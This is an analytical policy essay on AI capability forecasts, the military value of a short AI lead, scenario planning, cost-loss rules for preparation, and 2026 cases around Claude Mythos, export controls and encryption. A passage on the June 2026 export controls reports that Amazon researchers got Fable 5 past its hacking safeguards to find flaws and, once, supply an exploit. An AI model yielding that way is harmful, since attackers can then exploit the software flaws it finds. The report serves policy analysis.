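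An average pace also does not show which predictions are late. The 65 percent is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objects that the speed-up of AI research was only 17 percent of its predicted value, and that benchmark scores and data centres account for most of the higher figure. A reply there points out that revenue has since overtaken the forecast. But revenue can grow without AI improving itself, and everything in the scenario after March 2027 depends on a large speed-up of research.

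The authors now forecast from that speed-up directly. They estimate how many times faster programmers work with AI, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a factor of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and a factor of about 20 when a company would rather lose all its programmers than its AI. This gives

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

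or May 2028, counting from August 2026. The starting value matters a great deal. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave a factor of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would delay it until April 2030.

The title of *AI 2027* refers to the year its authors thought most likely for human-level AI, though their median dates were later even then. They moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each revision was about 18 months, half of a three-year planning period.

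### Could a lead of months be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as one big enough for complete world domination, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Advocates of winning an AI race usually avoid the term, and some speak of military superiority instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made their case in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

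Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself very quickly. That would also require the leader to turn better AI into weapons or cyber power within those months, and rivals to be unable to respond.

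In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that companies only need to automate AI research to start rapid self-improvement, because that work happens entirely on computers and doesn't require robots. *AI 2027* estimates that going from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything might take a year, but could plausibly be five times slower or faster. If it takes one year, China's lag of about seven months is more than half of that time, so the two countries could have very different AI for a while. If it takes five years, the same lag is only about 12 percent of the time, and China would stay close behind throughout.

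Fast programming alone would not produce the one-year version. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI workforce in March 2027 equals 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster, partly because experiments still need computing power. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found that AI had not yet shown it could carry out a whole research project on its own, and left open Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027. Current evidence for faster programming is much stronger than the evidence for an explosion of research.

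Even with fast self-improvement, the leader still needs usable military power. A rough way to compare a short lead with the Gulf War is

technological lead = calendar lead × speed-up of military research

Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of at least tenfold. At exactly tenfold, a lead of two and a half years becomes 25 years of technology, about the lead the coalition had in the Gulf War. A six-month lead becomes only five years, and would need a fiftyfold speed-up to reach 25. So for leads of months he relies on methods that need less production, chiefly superhuman hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces, along with smaller drone swarms and new biological weapons.

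The political scientist James Fearon doubts that ideas become military power so fast. He writes in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Someone with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to build factories, and an army then has to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The slow adoption of earlier military technology supports his view. Aschenbrenner expects multiplying robot factories to remove this limit, but he allows up to a decade for the economic effects, so this supports his argument about years more than his argument about months. Hacking doesn't require factories, which makes it the most credible route to a sudden advantage. But nobody has shown that AI can disable a whole country's armed forces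 while skilled defenders respond.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to Aschenbrenner's argument. He thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and interceptors could stop the rest. Fearon replies that a disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of an opponent's ten submarines at sea, it will destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, there is still almost a one in ten chance that at least one survives to retaliate. A defender can make the task harder by using decoys or by sending its weapons to randomly chosen locations, which no intelligence can predict.

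Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet can deter an invasion by any great power. But his reply is limited, because nuclear deterrence protects a state from conquest but not necessarily from sabotage or the theft of its secrets. It also doesn't protect a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. A short AI lead could be decisive against such a country without changing much between the United States and China.

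Rivals may also copy the leader's AI before the leader can use it. Aschenbrenner expects China to steal American algorithms unless companies greatly improve their security, and by August their security had not reached even the level *AI 2027* projected for 2026. In that scenario, DeepCent has the stolen model running by August 2027 but improves its AI only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less computing power. The real American advantage in computing power for training is about sixteenfold, so a stolen model would help most with attacks that need only a few copies of it.

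Each premise is possible, but a lead of months would require all of them to hold at once. The premise that rivals could not respond looks the least likely to hold when the rival is another nuclear power, even if AI research becomes very fast.

### Scenarios made for governments

Officials often want to know whether their plans would work in several different futures. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers combined five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three numbers of leading developers. That makes 30 combinations, from which they chose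 five for 2030:

- Progress stalls, and people get better at controlling AI of today's level.
- AI becomes much more capable but stays below AGI, and society depends on it in fragile ways.
- Two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control.
- A single actor does.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence that exists.

The organisers chose extreme cases because governments have neglected them. They included superintelligence under human control, though they thought it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They also treated the 2030 date as adjustable, since using 2027 or 2035 instead would change only how likely each outcome is. They believed even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify having a plan.

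A minister can't use such an exercise to learn when AI capabilities will matter for national security. Its five scenarios range from no progress to superintelligence, so almost any outcome would fit one of them. The exercise is useful because it makes officials work out what each scenario would require. The risk is that they treat the five as about equally likely, although three involve superintelligence by 2030 and the organisers gave none a probability.

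RAND's joint collection with Perry World House includes opposing arguments about whether speed is dangerous. The editors did not impose a definition of AGI or a common date. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who expects AI to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, thinks racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. A government could test this disagreement in an exercise by giving two teams the same capabilities but different information about each other.

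### Detail, probability and influence

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than others gave to a break for any reason. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that working through a specific case is useful even if that case is unlikely.

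The chances of successive steps multiply, as they did for the conditions in the G20 question. Suppose a scenario has six steps: AI takes over programming, research speeds up enormously, one country stays ahead, it turns its lead into military power, its rivals cannot respond, and its leaders decide to use the advantage. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 26 percent chance. At 70 percent each, it has a 12 percent chance. Requiring each step to happen by a set date lowers the chance further.

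In Dean's smaller poll, participants gave a 47 percent chance that the US government would discover a theft of weights within a month, and a 42 percent chance that a very large American computing cluster would be secure against the most capable states before 2028. If these events were independent, the chance of both would be about 20 percent, yet the scenario includes both. Dean raised the two estimates because the scenario already assumes fast AI progress and heavy government involvement. This is a legitimate use of conditional probability, but a reader who doubts the fast progress should also doubt the later steps.

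The outcome of the scenario can be much more likely than the exact events it describes, because other events could lead to the same outcome. If the scenario were one of 20 mutually exclusive routes to the same advantage, each with a 1 percent chance, the advantage would have a 20 percent chance. Critics who find an implausible step in the scenario have therefore refuted only one route, and need to show that the others fail too.

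Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project. If a warning about theft persuades companies to protect their models and no theft occurs, the forecast will look wrong even though it worked. A forecast could also make conflict more likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to RAND's joint collection, argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, even if the advantage was never possible. If both governments read in an essay that months matter, that belief could become more common.

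Lifland and colleagues now forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically possible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments restrict the training of new models in 2027, nobody will know whether the dates would have been right.

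## Deciding before the capability is proven

Governments can act on a forecast even when its date is very uncertain, if they know roughly what preparation would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Those two figures determine how likely the harm must be for preparation to be worthwhile.

### When a small probability is enough

Suppose a threat has probability p and would do damage D. Preparing costs C and would avoid an amount A of the damage. The average losses are

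without preparation: pD

with preparation: C + p(D − A)

Preparing gives the smaller loss when pA is greater than C, or

p > C / A

If preparation costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on the total damage D, so the size of a threat doesn't justify paying for a measure that wouldn't reduce it.

A minister who uses this rule can often decide without a precise forecast, since probabilities of 10 and 40 percent lead to the same decision. Small differences matter near the threshold, where forecasts of 4 and 6 percent lead to opposite decisions even though their Brier scores are nearly the same.

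The avoidable loss is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't show them whether a particular measure would change it. If the avoidable loss could be anywhere from 5 to 80, the threshold could be anywhere from 20 percent to about 1 percent. A planner who assumes a loss of 20,000 can justify preparing for almost anything. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of the common argument that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much.

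The rule also leaves out the option of preparing later. Suppose the threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a test next year will show for certain whether it is. Preparing now costs 1. If preparing after the test would still avoid the whole loss, waiting costs only 0.1 on average, because the government pays only if the test confirms the threat. But if waiting means that half of the avoidable loss, or 10, can no longer be prevented, the average cost of waiting is 0.1 × (1 + 10) = 1.1, and preparing now is slightly better.

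The rule also leaves out several considerations. The people who pay for the preparations may not be the people who benefit. A rival may respond to the preparations, which changes the probability. And a government may reasonably pay more than the rule suggests to avoid a loss the country could not recover from.

### Setting a trigger early enough

A planner who decides to wait needs to choose beforehand which test result will start the preparations. Suppose harm begins when AI models reach a time horizon of H hours, preparation takes L months, and the horizon doubles every T months. During the preparation the horizon will double L/T times, so the planner has to start when it reaches

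trigger = H / 2^(L/T)

Suppose harm begins when the horizon reaches 40 hours, and preparation takes 12 months. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it will double one and a half times during the preparation, so the trigger for starting is a horizon of about 14 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the trigger is about 7 hours.

| Preparation takes | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4.7 months |
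|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| 12 months | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 months | 5 hours | 1.2 hours |

If the planner assumes 8 months and the actual figure is 4.7, the 14-hour trigger leaves only seven months, and preparation finishes five months after harm begins. If the planner makes the opposite mistake, the 7-hour trigger leaves 20 months, and preparation finishes eight months early. Finishing early usually does less damage than finishing late.

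The trigger also has to specify the test conditions, above all the token limit. AISI's best models reached about 2 hours under its usual limit and about 14 hours under a higher one, so a planner with a 14-hour trigger would have kept waiting under the usual limit but should have started under the higher one. If companies use new models privately for three months before outsiders can test them, the planner should also add three months to L, which lowers the two 12-month triggers to about 11 and 4 hours. When the danger comes from open-weight models, their lag behind closed models offsets some of those three months.

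The formula assumes smooth growth, but the best horizon rises in steps, as companies finish new models. A model that multiplies the horizon by J uses up T × log₂(J) months of warning at once. With an 8-month doubling time, a fourfold jump uses up 16 months. If the best model has a 13-hour horizon, just below the trigger, and the next one reaches 52 hours, harm becomes possible before anyone has started preparing. UK AISI counts the April 2026 results of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

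A planner can allow for a fourfold jump by dividing the trigger by four, to about 3.5 or 1.7 hours. But the best models may have already passed such a low trigger, in which case preparation should start now. The other option is to shorten the preparation. If models jump straight to 40 hours, a country that has cut its preparation time from 12 months to six will be exposed for six months instead of 12.

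### Planning for forecasts to fail

Danzig (2011), a former Secretary of the Navy, makes faster preparation one of his main recommendations in *Driving in the Dark*. He supports efforts to improve forecasts, but wants the Pentagon to design its equipment and procedures on the assumption that long-term forecasts will probably be wrong. He notes that American defence planners in 1990 did not foresee the breakup of the Soviet Union, China's rapid rise, the attacks of September 2001 or the long wars that followed. He also cites Philip Tetlock's study, in which 284 experts answered more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics over 15 years, with little sign that their expertise made them more accurate.

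Danzig argues that predicting when something will happen is harder than predicting what will happen. Europeans had discussed a possible great war for decades before 1914. Yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, so even investors did not see that the war was about to start. Forecasters may likewise correctly predict what AI will do to weakly defended networks but get the year wrong.

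A government that can act faster depends less on forecasting the exact year. Roadside bombs caused between 50 and 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq from summer 2005 to spring 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for mine-resistant vehicles until late 2007. The threat was already visible, so the Pentagon didn't need a better long-range forecast. Danzig proposes a second, much faster purchasing system that the defence secretary could use in unexpected emergencies.

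He also recommends delaying some decisions. A weapons programme could choose its software late in development, when planners know more about the available technology and how soldiers will use the weapon. Where possible, equipment should be useful in more than one future. Systems that detect biological attacks look for a short list of known pathogens, which an attacker can modify. By contrast, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks, without anyone having to predict which virus it would be.

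Most of Danzig's evidence concerns forecasts many years or decades ahead, and he accepts that routine short-term predictions are generally right. Forecasts for one to three years fall between the two, so his evidence is a stronger reason to distrust exact dates than to ignore measured trends. Adaptability also costs money, since a standby vaccine plant is an expense even in years without an epidemic, so the cost-loss rule applies to adaptability too.

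### Planning for the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), RAND researchers Matan Chorev and Joel Predd point out that the September 2001 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's foreign policy. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult form the events might take. Chorev and Predd don't claim to know how AI will develop, but they argue that both optimists and sceptics should prepare for AI-driven crises this decade and work out the difficult trade-offs before a crisis forces the choice.

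The examples are all crises that happened, so they don't show how often a government that assumed the worst would have wasted its money. A plan for the worst case may also fail in a milder one. Danzig describes how, from the 1960s, the Pentagon judged most of its investments by whether they would help against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Planners assumed that forces ready for such a war could handle anything less demanding. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Abrams tank burned more fuel than supply lines could easily deliver, and armoured personnel carriers were especially vulnerable to roadside bombs. A government that plans only for a rival's superintelligence could similarly neglect problems like the weak passwords that attackers exploited in autumn 2026.

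Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful in many futures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models. These would be worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. More drastic measures, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if AI advances quickly, so officials should state that assumption and revisit it.

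Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans based on slow progress if AI either completes software projects that take several weeks without human help or automates more than half of AI research. They also want security policy to respond when a dangerous capability first appears, before the model is released. This requires government testers to have access to unreleased models.

Neither trigger would be early enough for the illustrative cyber threat. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, twice the horizon at which harm begins in that example. The research trigger could come earlier, but outsiders can't easily observe it. The companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does, but Sarma and colleagues expect competition and possible regulation to make them hesitant to share the figure.

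Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, without a dramatic change in policy. Officials may disagree about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances they can't fully anticipate. Sarma and colleagues therefore want a trigger to prompt a fresh assessment, not a fixed response. But the assessment could use up the time the trigger was supposed to provide. A reasonable compromise is to commit beforehand to cheap, reversible steps, such as briefing utilities and testing backups, and set a deadline for deciding on the expensive ones.

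### What false alarms cost

A government that follows the cost-loss rule should expect many false alarms. If it prepares for ten independent threats, each with a 5 percent chance of occurring, there is a 60 percent chance that none will occur. Every decision to prepare may have been sound, but the public will see ten warnings and no disaster, and may ignore the next one. Publishing the probability with each warning would help, since people could then judge the whole series.

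Unneeded restrictions also delay the benefits of AI. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than start-ups, barriers to open-source development, and limits on AI tools that defenders could already be using. These losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can measure how much research the restrictions prevented.

Warnings about a rival can also increase the danger. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the main risk for each country is that belief in an AI race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that it will fall behind. If a warning has that effect, preparing raises the probability of harm, and the simple rule no longer gives the right answer.

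### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had unusually strong evidence of capability when it made its decision about Mythos Preview. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples of the thousands of serious flaws the model had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Nobody had reported criminals using AI this capable, so the harm was still a projection. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

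The company withheld the model from the public. It gave access, along with up to $100 million in free use, to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in June and gave a timeframe for the projection, saying that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

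Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a separate search of open-source software, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. It had yet to report another 827. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic explains that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained and that it had probably missed some fixes, but it accepts that maintainers are overloaded.

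Companies that repair their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A head start therefore seems most useful to organisations with enough staff to act on it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction because he thought the software industry needed the time to prepare. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was much more sceptical in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a public relations success, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. AISI's tests are independent evidence that Mythos was unusually good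 at carrying out whole attacks, but they don't show whether it was better at finding flaws. Schneier is right that outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's figures.

The restriction gave defenders little time before another closed model caught up. GPT-5.5 also completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in spring 2026, and by June Anthropic was citing it as a publicly available alternative. Open-weight models had not matched Mythos Preview by early December, eight months after the announcement. The forecast of 6 to 12 months runs until June 2027, but people could still disagree about whether it came true because "many" and "Mythos-class" are imprecise. The amount of harm the restriction prevented is harder to judge, because nobody knows which of the flaws attackers would have found first.

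Anthropic could also reverse the decision gradually. In October it created three levels of access for security professionals, which include a newer Mythos model.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government had much weaker public evidence when it acted on 12 June. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking, and limited Mythos 5 to selected users. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply an exploit.

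Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any trick. The statement did not mention an exploit, so the evidence may have been somewhat stronger than the statement suggests. Other explanations are political. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order was part of the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

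Officials published no estimate of the harm they expected or how likely it was, so outsiders can't apply the cost-loss rule to the decision. The order to suspend foreigners' access covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone. Two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department let listed trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

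A short, reversible stop can be reasonable when officials need time to examine a possible danger. After this one, Anthropic added a better filter to Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), it also agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. But the government might have negotiated these improvements without withdrawing the models.

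The policy harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the order shut out cyber defenders in allied countries, and that the EU lost its access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. It adds that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an anonymous industry source predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off.

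Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the action an overreaction to predictable concerns. In comments that PYMNTS quotes, he said the government had done "no preparatory work" and had hired none of the experts it needed. The Center for American Progress argues that the order effectively turned a voluntary testing scheme into a licensing one. Both critics are from the other side of American politics, but Anthropic's position supports part of their complaint. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

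An agreed trigger would have made the decision easier to defend. Anthropic thinks no developer can make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so a rule allowing withdrawal after any failure would stop nearly every release. The government could instead specify what a bypass must let an ordinary user do to justify a suspension, how testers will confirm it, and how long the suspension may last. Without such criteria, nobody can tell from the public record whether the order prevented harm or was a false alarm, though its quick reversal and the evidence made public so far suggest a false alarm.

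### Encryption, December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published even less about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December. But The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. Like the companies, the centre saw no immediate threat. The projected danger is that someone else will find the same weaknesses, or develop them into a practical attack, before organisations have replaced the affected algorithms.

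Both companies now plan to adopt newer standards by mid-2027 for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They say the weaknesses do not affect these standards. On 2 December, before the public announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change.

Encryption often has to change long before an attack is possible, because an opponent can record messages now and decrypt them later. Messages are at risk if

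years they must stay secret + years the change takes > years until an attack works

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption takes three years, and a practical attack on the old encryption is eight years away. The last message sent under the old encryption should stay secret until year 13, but an opponent who saved it could read it in year 8. Even messages sent today would be exposed two years too soon. Replacing digital signatures, which prove who sent something, is usually less urgent, because an opponent can't use a future attack to deceive someone today.

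Organisations also had a strong reason to change already, since a large enough quantum computer would break much of today's encryption. Acting now therefore adds only the cost of hurrying. If changing early adds 0.2 to the bill and would avoid a loss of 20, a 1 percent chance of an early attack is enough to justify the extra cost, so the decision can be right even if nobody ever exploits the weaknesses.

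Hurrying is also risky, because engineers who replace encryption quickly may cause outages or introduce new flaws. Danzig's advice to favour adaptable equipment applies here. If engineers build systems that let them replace an algorithm with a software update, they will need less time to respond to the next discovery and will depend less on accurate forecasts.

It is too early to know whether the companies' new deadline is realistic or whether other organisations will follow. If the companies publish their methods once the affected systems have changed, outsiders will be better able to judge the urgency by estimating how much computing an attack would have needed and how long a rival would have taken to discover the attack.
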